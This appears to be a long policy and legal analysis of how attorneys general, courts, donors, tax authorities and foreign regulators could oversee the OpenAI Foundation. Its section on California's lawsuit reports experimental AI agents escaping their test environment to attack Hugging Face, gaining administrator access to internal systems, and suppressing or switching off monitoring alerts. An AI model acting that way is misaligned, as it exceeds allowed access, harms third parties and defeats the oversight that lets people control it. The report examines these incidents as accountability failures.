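An attorney general should look at where the money goes as well as how much there is. A charity that controls a company can easily end up paying for things the company would otherwise pay for itself. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a group that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seem to have paid for the same thing from company funds. The Foundation also has a programme to bring AI tools and training to other charities, and if those tools are mostly ChatGPT, the programme brings OpenAI customers. The Foundation may also hesitate to fund researchers who look for flaws in OpenAI's models.

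A much larger sum may be at risk because OpenAI has proposed that AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake. It has not said whether its own stake would come from new shares or from existing holders. If it came entirely from the Foundation, which now owns about 22% of the company, the charity would lose nearly a quarter of its shares and the other investors would lose none.

Grants are only part of the Foundation's work. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that tax forms are poorly suited to showing whether OpenAI's products serve humanity. If the Foundation gave away 5% a year but never questioned a model release, its tax return would still look excellent.

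### What to ask for each year

Someone who checks the OpenAI agreements should ask the same questions every year, in writing, so that the next official can compare the answers:

- **Safety decisions.** A list of every model, training run and restart that the Safety and Security Committee reviewed, with the date, the decision and the reasons its members wrote down at the time.
- **Incidents.** For each serious failure, the day when staff first noticed it and the day when they told the committee. A gap of weeks is a bad sign whatever the explanation.
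- **Staff.** The names and employers of the people who work for the committee, its budget, and any request for staff or data that the company refused.
- **Boards.** How many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and how the company decided which of its directors are independent.
- **Private interests.** Directors' and senior managers' holdings, set against the company's largest contracts, with minutes showing who took part in each decision.
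- **Ownership.** The Foundation's percentage of the company before and after each issue of new shares, and every written approval it gave to the company.
- **Money.** Grants approved, grants paid and a timetable for the $25 billion, together with any grant that pays for something the company would normally buy itself.

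## Going to court: removing trustees, recovering money and blocking decisions

An official who gets unsatisfactory answers to those questions, or none, can ask a judge to step in. Attorneys general seldom do this with large charities, because letters and settlements cost less. But both sides consider what a judge would probably order when they negotiate, so the law on remedies affects even disputes that never reach court.

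### What a judge can order

The mildest useful order is an accounting, which makes trustees show what the charity received, what it spent and who got the money. An injunction, like the temporary one in the Hershey case, forbids or requires a decision.

A judge can also make trustees repay money. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee who breaches a duty owes either the amount needed to restore the trust to where it would have been without the breach or the profit the trustee made from it, whichever is larger. Suppose a trustee has the trust pay $12 million for land worth $8 million and takes a $1 million commission from the seller. The trustee owes the $4 million the trust lost, because that is more than the commission. If the price had been a fair $8 million, the trust would have lost nothing, but the trustee would still owe the $1 million.

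Very large losses are hard to recover, so an attorney general has to stop a very bad deal before it closes. If OpenAI's nonprofit gave up $100 billion too much in 2025, its directors could never pay that back. The value would have gone to investors, and a buyer who pays a fair price without knowing of a breach can generally keep what he bought. Delaware also lets a nonprofit's certificate of incorporation excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty.

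Removing a trustee or director is often more useful than recovering money, because it changes who makes later decisions. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a judge can remove a trustee for a serious breach or for persistently failing to run the trust well, and can put someone else in charge while the case is pending. Directors of a Delaware corporation are harder to remove. The state's corporation statute lets a judge remove them after a conviction or a finding of disloyalty, at the request of the corporation or its shareholders. It doesn't mention the attorney general, who would probably have to rely on the court's older, general power over charities.

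Judges can also change a charity's purpose, under a doctrine called *cy pres* (roughly, "as near as possible"), when the original purpose has become impossible, impractical or wasteful. That might suit a school with a large endowment and few pupils. It would hardly ever fit the OpenAI Foundation, whose purpose is so broad that it can't easily become impossible. An attorney general should be wary if the directors ask for the change, since a looser purpose is harder to enforce against them.

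### What the state has to prove

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors did their job and will not second-guess those who informed themselves, had no personal stake and honestly believed they were serving the organisation. The rule exists because judges know less than boards about running a business, and any failure looks foreseeable afterwards. Competent people would also refuse to serve if every bad outcome could cost them their savings.

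Under the rule, how a board reached its decision matters more than the result. If the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee approved a model after reading the test results and questioning the engineers who objected, and criminals then used the model to shut down a hospital, an attorney general who sued the committee would almost certainly lose. If the members had instead approved it by email, without the test results, because a rival was about to launch, the state would have a case even if nothing went wrong, though it would need the emails to prove it.

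As in the Kirby case, judges defer much less when directors have a conflict of interest. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who sit on the boards of two companies owe full loyalty to both, and required proof that a merger between the two was fair. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are in a similar position. If they gave up the Class N shares on terms that suited the company, a judge might well make them prove that the terms were fair to the charity. The argument is weaker for a decision to release a model, because that isn't a bargain between the Foundation and the company.

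### Howard Hughes and the empty board

An attorney general has the easiest case when nobody is legally in charge. Howard Hughes set up the Howard Hughes Medical Institute as a Delaware nonprofit corporation in 1953 and gave it all the shares of Hughes Aircraft, a defence contractor. He was its only trustee, and he died in April 1976 without a valid will or a named successor. Two of his senior aides, Frank William Gay and Chester Davis, kept running the institute through an executive committee, while William Lummis, the cousin who administered Hughes's estate, disputed their authority.

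Delaware's attorney general asked the Court of Chancery to settle who controlled the charity. In January 1984, in *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, the court held that it could appoint trustees itself, and that spring it named eight. They included Lummis and Gay, as well as outsiders such as Irving Shapiro, a former head of the chemical company DuPont, and Hanna Gray, the president of the University of Chicago. The new board put Hughes Aircraft up for auction. In June 1985, General Motors beat Ford and Boeing with an offer worth about $5.2 billion, with $2.7 billion in cash and the rest in a new class of General Motors shares.

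The state succeeded largely because it had little to prove. A death certificate and the institute's bylaws showed that the only trustee's seat was vacant, so the judge did not have to find that Gay or Davis had done anything wrong. He also left the sale to the new trustees, who had no reason to consider anything but the institute's interests. In the Hershey case, by contrast, a politician and a judge weighed a sale price against jobs. But for the eight years between Hughes's death and the appointments, the managers of a large defence company answered to a board of doubtful legality.

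The OpenAI Foundation is also a Delaware corporation, so a judge could presumably fill its board in the same way if all the directors left at once. That is plausible, since most of OpenAI's staff demanded in November 2023 that the whole board resign. But departing directors usually choose their successors first, and an attorney general who wanted independent directors would have to ask the court within days.

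### The Bishop Estate

The Bishop Estate in Hawaii, which a Hawaiian princess created in her will to support the Kamehameha Schools, owned about 8% of the state's land and had invested $500 million in the bank Goldman Sachs. The justices of the state's Supreme Court had chosen all five of its highly paid trustees, who included a former president of the state Senate and a former speaker of the state House.

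On 9 August 1997 a Honolulu newspaper published *Broken Trust*, an essay in which five prominent residents accused the trustees of mismanaging the trust and enriching themselves. Within days the governor asked the attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. She had unusually good evidence because the trust already reported to a probate court. An outsider the court had appointed to examine the accounts found that the trustees had held back about $350 million of income that they could have spent on education.

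In September 1998 Bronster asked the court to remove trustees and make them repay money. Two of the five, Oswald Stender and Gerard Jervis, had already sued to remove a third, Lokelani Lindsey, over how she treated the schools. A judge ordered her permanent removal on 6 May 1999. The next day another judge, Kevin Chang, temporarily removed four of the trustees, including Lindsey and Jervis, and accepted Stender's offer to step aside. By the end of the year all five had left permanently.

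The Internal Revenue Service probably did more than the state to bring about the May order. It had threatened to end the trust's tax exemption unless the trustees went, and losing the exemption would have cost the schools an enormous sum. Keeping the trustees during a long trial would have put the charity at risk, so Chang didn't have to decide whether every accusation against them was true.

Bronster was no longer in office by then. Hawaii's governor appoints the attorney general with the Senate's consent, and on 28 April 1999, nine days before Chang's order, the Senate refused her a second term by 14 votes to 11. Two of the trustees had helped to lead the legislature, so the case very likely played some part, though senators had other complaints about the governor's team.

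The attempts to punish the trustees went less well. The state's claim for repayment ended in a settlement paid mostly by insurers. Judges threw out criminal charges against two trustees because of how prosecutors had handled the grand jury. The main result was a new board, whose members were paid a fraction of what the old trustees had received.

Much of what helped Bronster is missing at OpenAI. No court examines the Foundation's accounts every year, and no director has publicly accused another since 2023. An attorney general would have to use subpoenas to build the kind of record that a judge in Hawaii already had on file.

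### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

In September 2026 Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in October, and on 16 November it sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

The facts of the attack are mostly undisputed. OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. According to KQED, the models had been told to hack but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. In July hundreds of AI agents running on those models did both, attacking Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

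In its complaint, the California Attorney General's office argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the incident. The company builds safeguards into its public models but left them out of the experimental ones, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled tests of those models. The state alleges that OpenAI then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it. The state blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

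The state cites other incidents to show that the danger continues. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Agents also gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the 80 are cases of lost control that the company reported, not confirmed attacks.

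More worryingly, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI will no doubt tell the judge that it has fixed the problems behind the July attack, and this finding is the state's best response to that claim.

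The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about safety and letting agents into other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld most of a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. That precedent probably explains why Bonta's lawyers stress that OpenAI "knowingly" developed dangerous models.

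The size of the penalties depends on how the judge counts violations. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But judges can also count misleading statements by how many people received them. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, based on more than 200,000 violations. If the judge counts that way, OpenAI's assurances about safety could cost it far more than the attacks. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests models.

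OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He has a point, since Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit filed four days earlier, also named Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. But this is a weak defence, because other companies' violations wouldn't excuse OpenAI's. OpenAI's better argument is that it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and warned the organisations affected. No court had ruled on either claim by early December 2026.

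### The subpoenas

The state also accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

In October Pusateri had told CBS News that OpenAI looked forward to giving the office information. After the suit he said it had "engaged constructively", which doesn't address the specific accusation. OpenAI may have had fair reasons to hold some material back, such as unrepaired weaknesses in other organisations' systems or advice from its lawyers. Those are reasons to agree on confidential handling, but they don't explain sending blog posts to an investigator.

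The state could have only asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas. Suing gives it a broader right to documents and sworn testimony, though OpenAI will contest the requests one by one. The 2025 memorandum offered another route, because it requires OpenAI to give the attorney general timely information about its operations and sends disputes to the same San Francisco court. If the state has described the company's answers accurately, the failure to provide that information looks like the simplest breach of the memorandum to prove.

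### Why the suit leaves out charity law

The caption of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance section of California's Civil Code, not charity law or the memorandum. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for the state, is not among the eight lawyers listed under Bonta's name. In September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta said he was watching whether AI companies obeyed consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. He was speaking of the whole industry, and charities don't control most AI companies, so his omission of charity law proves little by itself.

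The choice changes what the case can achieve:

| | California's suit | A charity-law suit over the same attack |
|---|---|---|
| For whom does the state act? | The people of California | The Foundation's beneficiaries |
| Whom does it sue? | The Foundation and OpenAI Group | Mainly the Foundation's directors |
| What must it prove? | Misleading, unlawful or unreasonably dangerous conduct | Disloyalty, or a failure to supervise in bad faith |
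| Who would pay? | The Foundation and OpenAI Group, to public funds | The directors, to the Foundation |
| What could a judge change? | How the company tests models | Who sits on the Foundation's board, and what staff must report to it |

Bonta had good reasons to choose the consumer claims. He can sue the company directly, which New York's attorney general could not do under charity law in 1980, and he doesn't have to overcome the business judgment rule. He also avoids a trial about whether the conditions he negotiated a year earlier were strong enough.

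But the suit treats the Foundation as a wrongdoer, whereas a charity case would treat it as the injured party. The Foundation now shares the company's interest in persuading a judge that the company's testing was safe enough, although the Foundation's own committee is supposed to judge that independently. Bonta could spare the Foundation's beneficiaries most of the cost of a penalty by seeking money only from OpenAI Group and asking for court orders against the Foundation.

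Many other states can bring consumer claims. On 14 October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, alleging that ChatGPT's design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). But only California and Delaware have clear authority over the Foundation as a charity. If they don't use it, other states probably can't make up for it.

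### What a charity claim would need

California can still sue. It reserved its other rights in the memorandum, and state law generally gives the attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets. The most likely claim is that the directors failed to supervise. Delaware courts hold directors liable if they make no real effort to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. OpenAI's Foundation has a safety committee, so its directors are in a better position than Blue Bell's were. The state would have to show that warnings such as the server crash on 4 July never reached the committee because the directors made no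 serious effort to get them there, or that the warnings arrived and the members did nothing.

Bonta's accusation about growth comes close to another charity claim. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group's directors to decide safety questions on the mission alone, so a board that put growth first on those questions would break that rule. But a "culture" among staff isn't a decision by directors, so the state would need minutes or messages that link the two. The documents it gets in the present case might include them.

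Witnesses would help as much as documents, and the best ones would be staff who had warned their managers. Other states may be discouraging such warnings. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, Alabama has subpoenaed the names of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern. An engineer who expects his name to end up in a state file may decide not to put a warning in writing.

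A claim based on directors' private interests would be hard to make. According to a report carried by ArcaMax, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, asked Bonta to act on OpenAI's deal with the chipmaker Cerebras. The coalition called the Cerebras shares held by Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo and Sutskever "evidence of self-dealing" and cited section 5233 of California's Corporations Code. That section lets a court make a director repay gains from a deal with his own charity unless the deal was fair and the other directors properly approved it. But it covers only deals made by nonprofits incorporated in California, and the Foundation is incorporated outside California and is not a party to the Cerebras deal. The state would probably have to rely instead on the directors' duty to supervise the company.

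### What makes attorneys general hold back

Suits against rich defendants take years and can occupy most of a small office's staff, and a loss makes the next charity's board less afraid of a warning letter from the attorney general. Delay also favours the defendant. By the time a judge rules on OpenAI's testing practices of July 2026, for example, the company will be testing quite different models.

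An attorney general can suffer politically for suing or for not suing. Fisher opposed the Hershey sale during a campaign and still lost the election, and Bronster lost her post over a case that turned out well for the schools. California filed its suit 13 days after the 2026 election. The timing may have been deliberate, but sending a subpoena in October, receiving poor answers and drafting a complaint would also have taken until about then.

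A suit can also hurt the charity. If OpenAI Group paid a $1 billion penalty, the Foundation would bear about $220 million of it through its 22% stake. A fall in the share price could cost the Foundation far more, since a 10% drop would take about $19 billion off the stake at the price investors paid in March. The risk of such a loss would be a strong reason to settle quietly if the charity were a school that depends on its investments. It is a weaker reason at the OpenAI Foundation, because its beneficiaries include everyone an escaped AI agent might harm, and a more careful company with a lower share price might serve them better.

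California also has its own money at stake. It attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times reports that this helped turn a multibillion-dollar state deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but such interests may affect how much a state asks for. Florida's attorney general, whose state has much less to lose, sought a temporary order to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless an outside party oversaw it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. California, by contrast, has asked for safer testing and for money.

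## When the attorney general does not act: donors, beneficiaries, tax authorities and specialist regulators

California and Delaware may never bring a charity case against the OpenAI Foundation's directors. American law gives few other people the right to bring one, and the bodies that could supervise a charity in some other way each have a different main concern:

| Possible supervisor | What it can see | What it can do | How it tends to fail |
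|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries, past and present | How the charity treats the people it serves | Ask a judge for an order, if the court lets them sue | Courts usually turn them away |
| Donors | What the charity promised them, and whatever a lawsuit uncovers | Ask a judge for an order | They sue late, or for reasons of their own |
| Internal Revenue Service | Annual returns and audits | Impose taxes or end the tax exemption | The charity pays the penalty |
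| Securities and Exchange Commission | A listed company's accounts and contracts | Make the company disclose more | It protects shareholders, not beneficiaries |
| Danish foundation regulator | Accounts, charters and auditors' reports | Remove directors and veto some decisions | It checks legality and leaves judgment to the board |

### The Hershey alumni

Milton Hershey had his school's graduates form an alumni association in 1930, and its office was on the trust's land. Around 1990 its leaders began to complain that the trustees were using the money for things other than needy children. The attorney general's office investigated for a year, and the association contributed millions of dollars to the process. In December 2001 the office concluded that the trustees were departing from the deed.

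The office said then that replacing people would not be enough and the trust needed structural reform. Yet when it loosened the reform agreement in 2003, the reason given in the new text was the change of trustees. The association sued that September to restore the old terms, and asked the court to appoint a guardian and a temporary trustee to look after the pupils' interests in the case.

The trial judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing, and an appeal court reversed him in January 2005 by four votes to three. Judge Pellegrini, who had dissented when the same court blocked the sale of the company, wrote the majority opinion. Pennsylvania already let people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust enforce it, and he used five factors to decide who has one:

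- how extraordinary the trustees' conduct and the requested remedy are
- whether there are signs of misconduct
- whether the attorney general is available and effective
- who the beneficiaries are and how they relate to the charity
- the particular circumstances of the case.

Pellegrini thought the alumni easily met the test. The trust had grown from $200 million in 1970 to $5.5 billion while serving fewer children, and the attorney general had agreed to undo his own reforms. Pellegrini also addressed the usual objection to private suits, that they would drain charities' money and harass their trustees. He called that risk "virtually non-existent" here because the association wanted only to find out why the agreement had changed.

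He also observed that Pennsylvania's attorney general claimed to protect the surrounding community as well as the pupils. That makes it risky to rely on the attorney general alone. In 1963 the attorney general's office joined the trustees in getting $50 million and 500 acres out of the trust to build a medical centre for Penn State University. When the trustees and the attorney general agree, nobody in court is responsible for arguing for the children.

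Pennsylvania's highest court reversed the decision in December 2006. Eakin (2006), in *In re Milton Hershey School*, wrote that the alumni association "loses nothing and gains nothing" from the dispute. Under the deed, children stop being beneficiaries when they finish school, so letting graduates sue would give them a role the founders had denied them. Milton Hershey could have amended the deed after the association was formed, but he didn't.

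Eakin distinguished two earlier cases, one about a Catholic diocese whose bishop helped choose a trust's scholarship winners and the other about a historical society that had shared a building with a chapel since 1918 and was about to be evicted. Unlike the alumni, the diocese and the society each had a role in the charity's work or a loss of its own. Eakin didn't want graduates to become a "shadow board". Attorneys general from Massachusetts, Maine, New Hampshire and North Dakota had filed briefs supporting Pennsylvania's attorney general, according to the counsel list in *In re Milton Hershey School*. In February 2007 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania declined to reconsider.

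Eakin read the deed fairly, and a school with thousands of graduates has reason to worry about answering to all of them. But the ruling leaves the pupils with nobody to sue for them when the attorney general does not act. The pupils are children who live at the school, and a child whom the school never admits is unlikely to sue over it. Graduates would make good watchdogs because they know the school and no longer depend on it, but the court denied them standing because they had left. Eakin suggested that they take their complaints to the attorney general, whose decision they were contesting. Under Pellegrini's test, a court would at least consider whether the attorney general is doing the job.

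Pennsylvania's courts still turn such groups away. In 2022 a Philadelphia judge refused to let a society that claimed a special interest join a case about a city museum's collection, according to a later opinion from Pennsylvania Courts (2024).

Neither judge's approach would help anyone sue the OpenAI Foundation. Under Eakin's, a person has no standing if their only interest is one they share with the rest of the public, which is true of everyone when the beneficiaries are all of humanity. Pellegrini's factors favour a small group with long ties to the charity. A company that OpenAI's agents attacked could sue for its own losses, but that ordinary injury claim would not make the Foundation's directors follow the mission.

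### Musk v. Altman

Donors know what a charity promised them, and some can afford good lawyers, but American courts used to bar them from suing. Under the 1959 summary of trust law that Pellegrini quotes, the founder of a charitable trust and his heirs had no standing to enforce it. The Uniform Trust Code reversed this, so in many states the founder can now sue. Donors to nonprofit corporations usually have a harder time, because they have to show that their gifts came with binding terms.

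Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had broken it by building a for-profit business. He asked the court to award $150 billion to charity, remove Altman and end the for-profit structure. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California does not seek Altman's removal or an end to the for-profit structure.

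After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously, on 18 May 2026, that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. Under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop once they found a claim too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a trust. Two law professors had testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports, but no court has ruled on whether they were right.

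The time limit runs from when the plaintiff knew, or reasonably should have known, of the harm. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the charitable-trust claim, November 2021 for the claim that Microsoft had helped, and August 2022 for unjust enrichment. Musk sued in August 2024 and added Microsoft that November, so the limit was two years for unjust enrichment and three years for the other two claims. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm and Microsoft's first investment in 2019, before all three cut-offs.

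Time limits on lawsuits exist because memories fade and because other people rely on what has been done. Reliance is a strong reason here, since investors have since put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. But a short limit works badly when a charity changes gradually. A donor can show little harm from the first small change, and by the time the harm is obvious, the limit may have been running for years.

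California's attorney general generally has ten years to sue. If the time limits for the 2019 change began when it was announced, a donor's three years ended in 2022 and the state's ten end in 2029. For the 2025 recapitalization the dates would be 2028 and 2035, though California has promised not to object to that deal. Earlier donors might still challenge the recapitalization as a new breach. Few recent donors could join them, since the nonprofit reported only $4,433 in contributions on its 2024 tax return.

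Musk said he would appeal, arguing that the ruling set a precedent for looting charities. It set no such precedent, because it decided a question of timing and not what directors may do. His appeal seems unlikely to succeed, since appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact when there is strong evidence for them. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the judge said that when Musk should have known was a question of fact, and that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

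Musk couldn't appeal immediately because antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending in the same case. On 19 May his lawyers asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which federal procedure allows when there is no just reason for delay. Mondaq reports that by mid-August 2026 she had not granted the request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. Musk's AI company, xAI, did appeal to the Ninth Circuit that summer, but in a different case about trade secrets.

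In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the remaining issues. The talks are confidential, and the mediator need only tell the court whether they took place and whether they succeeded. Musk could therefore give up his appeal on the charity claims in return for something useful to xAI, without anyone representing the Foundation's beneficiaries in the talks. The main objection to relying on donors is that a donor controls his own lawsuit and can give it up for private benefit.

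The trial still produced useful sworn testimony about the safety committee and about executives' private investments, which two state investigations had not made public. But OpenAI also used the case to subpoena several nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring, including the San Francisco Foundation, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. It asked for messages about their funding and any ties to Musk. A small group that gets such a subpoena has to pay lawyers to answer it, even if it never spoke to Musk.

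### Public charities and private foundations

Since 1969, federal tax law has treated private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, more strictly than public charities. A private foundation must pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. With few exceptions, it may not do business with its directors or main donors, even at a fair price. It also may not control a large business. The foundation and those people together can generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated outsiders control the company.

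Under these rules, the Hershey trust would have had to pay out 5% of its assets a year. When it was worth $8.8 billion, that would have been $440 million, or about $259,000 for each of the school's 1,700 pupils, and the trustees could hardly have spent that much without admitting more children. The limit on voting stock would have pressed them to give up most of their 77% of the votes, though Congress allowed extra time for old holdings. Federal law would therefore have pushed them towards the sale that Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop.

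The trust is exempt because it counts as a supporting organization, a charity that exists to serve a public charity and is closely tied to it. A school is a public charity however it is funded. In 2006 Congress tightened the rules for supporting organizations, mainly for those with the loosest ties to the charities they serve. Some of these must pay out at least 3.5% of their assets and obey the limits on business holdings. The Hershey school's tie to its trust is about as close as it can be, because all the school's managers sit on the board of the company that acts as trustee.

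The OpenAI Foundation reaches the same result by a different route. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, Ellen Aprill explains why it still qualifies as a public charity after the recapitalization, despite speculation that it had become a private foundation. The main test for a charity like this is whether at least a third of its support over five years came from the public. Only a small part of any one large gift counts towards that share, and interest and dividends count against it.

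OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports a public share of 86.75%. That share is based on little money, since total support from 2020 to 2024 was $8.87 million, of which about $7.7 million was public. If the charity had also received $14.2 million in dividends or interest, the total would have reached $23.1 million and the public share would have fallen to a third. At 4% interest, $1 billion earns that much in under five months.

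Gains from selling shares don't count in the public support test, so the Foundation can sell shares to fund grants without harming its status as long as it spends the money quickly. A charity whose public support falls below a third can still qualify with as little as 10% if it shows that it operates like a public charity. The tax agency also sometimes leaves an unusually large gift out of the calculation. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Determining Unusual Grant Exclusion for Public Support* (2026) describes a private ruling in which it did so. The Foundation's status looks safe for now, but keeping it will take planning, and it depends hardly at all on how well the Foundation serves humanity.

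Reclassification would force the Foundation to pay out more than $8 billion a year, based on its value at the end of 2025. That is about eight times what it planned to spend in 2026. The limit on business holdings would matter even more. The rules usually measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and the Class N shares elect all of them, so selling a few ordinary shares to get below 20% would not be enough. The Foundation would probably have to give up the Class N shares and lose the control that two attorneys general spent a year preserving.

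The Foundation would have one good reply, because both rules make an exception for a business that itself carries out the charity's purpose. Its 2024 return already lists the free release of an AI model among the charity's accomplishments, on the theory that the company's work is the mission. If that argument succeeded, the Foundation could keep control of OpenAI and would have little to pay out, because its shares would drop out of the payout calculation. If it failed, the Foundation would become a generous grantmaker with no say over OpenAI. Neither outcome is what the Foundation's critics mostly want, so reclassification would be a poor remedy.

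The Internal Revenue Service can do more damage than most supervisors, as the Bishop Estate's trustees learned, but its threat is blunter at the OpenAI Foundation. If the Foundation lost its exemption, it would owe corporate tax when it sold shares, up to about $1.7 billion on a sale of $8 billion, which would leave less for grants. The agency also learns little from the annual return, which, like California's form, covers the charity's deals with its directors but not the company's. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, the tax scholar Aprill and a colleague, Loui, warned that depleted budgets would make it hard for state and federal regulators to weigh in effectively.

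### What a stock market listing would reveal

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, may soon know more about OpenAI than any charity regulator. Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition has written to the commission, want it to pause the planned listing or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses the risks in its structure. Nobody has published an appraisal of what the Foundation received in 2025. But Aguilar and Bracy go too far when they say that no independent appraiser confirmed it got fair value, since Delaware hired an investment bank.

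A listed company must disclose deals above $120,000 in which a director or senior executive has a material interest. If OpenAI listed, it would probably have to describe its dealings with Cerebras and Helion, and investors would also expect it to disclose the terms of the Foundation's warrant and Class N shares. An attorney general could read all of this for free. But the Securities and Exchange Commission has proposed lighter disclosure for the most valuable new listings, and because its role is only to make sure investors have the facts, it cannot object that a deal is unfair to a charity.

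Clear disclosure could still help the mission. If the prospectus warns that the directors may hold back a profitable model for safety reasons, shareholders will find it harder to claim later that the company misled them.

### Denmark's foundation regulator

American tax law mostly keeps private foundations from controlling companies, but Denmark allows it and supervises the foundations that do so. Under a 2014 act, the Danish Business Authority must agree before a company-owning foundation changes its charter or takes an extraordinary step that could endanger its purpose. It can demand information from the board and the auditor, and it can remove directors who are plainly unfit.

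Foundations must also state each year whether they follow a national code of good governance, and explain any departure from it. The code recommends that most of a foundation's directors should not also sit on the board of a company it controls, unless that company is a wholly owned holding company. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so under these rules the Foundation would have to explain the overlap every year.

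A recent test of a Danish foundation's control came at Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the company's shares and 77% of the votes. In October 2025, after the company lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation wanted a more sweeping change to the board than the chairman, Helge Lund, would accept. He and six other independent directors agreed to step down. In November the foundation used its votes to install a new board under Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who was already chair of the foundation.

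The foundation replaced the company's board without losing the company, an outcome OpenAI's directors could not count on in November 2023. But the episode tested the foundation more than its regulator, because a shareholder with most of the votes can replace a board without a regulator's permission. The episode also weakens a comparison that The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in January 2026, in which critics of OpenAI credited the Danish foundation with a fully independent board, because by then the same man chaired the foundation's board and the company's.

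The Danish regulator checks whether a board has obeyed the law and its charter, and leaves business judgment to the directors. That suits a foundation whose founder wanted a thriving drug company. It would be less useful at OpenAI, where the hardest decisions are about whether a model is safe enough. A safety committee that followed its procedures would probably satisfy such a regulator even if it had decided badly.

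### Ways to fill the gap

The cheapest proposal for the state is to let more people sue. Pellegrini's factors would work reasonably well for a charity like the Hershey school, because few groups could meet them. For the OpenAI Foundation, a court would have to let almost anyone sue, including OpenAI's competitors, who could use the suit to learn trade secrets or delay a product. Legislators could limit the harm by barring competitors and allowing plaintiffs to seek only records or an order that the charity follow its own rules, not money.

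California's attorney general can let a private person, called a relator, bring a charity case in the state's name, usually at that person's own expense and under the attorney general's control. A relator needs no special interest in the charity, so this works even when the beneficiaries are everyone on earth. But an attorney general who doesn't want a case brought can refuse permission.

Eakin's opinion points to another route, in which the founding document gives an outside body a role. The OpenAI Foundation's certificate could name an independent group with the right to inspect safety records and go to court. In 2025 OpenAI convened a commission of nonprofit leaders, which held forums across California, recommended a clearer separation between the mission and the business, and then disbanded. A permanent commission with the right to sue would cost little, and the attorneys general could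 have asked for one while they still had leverage.

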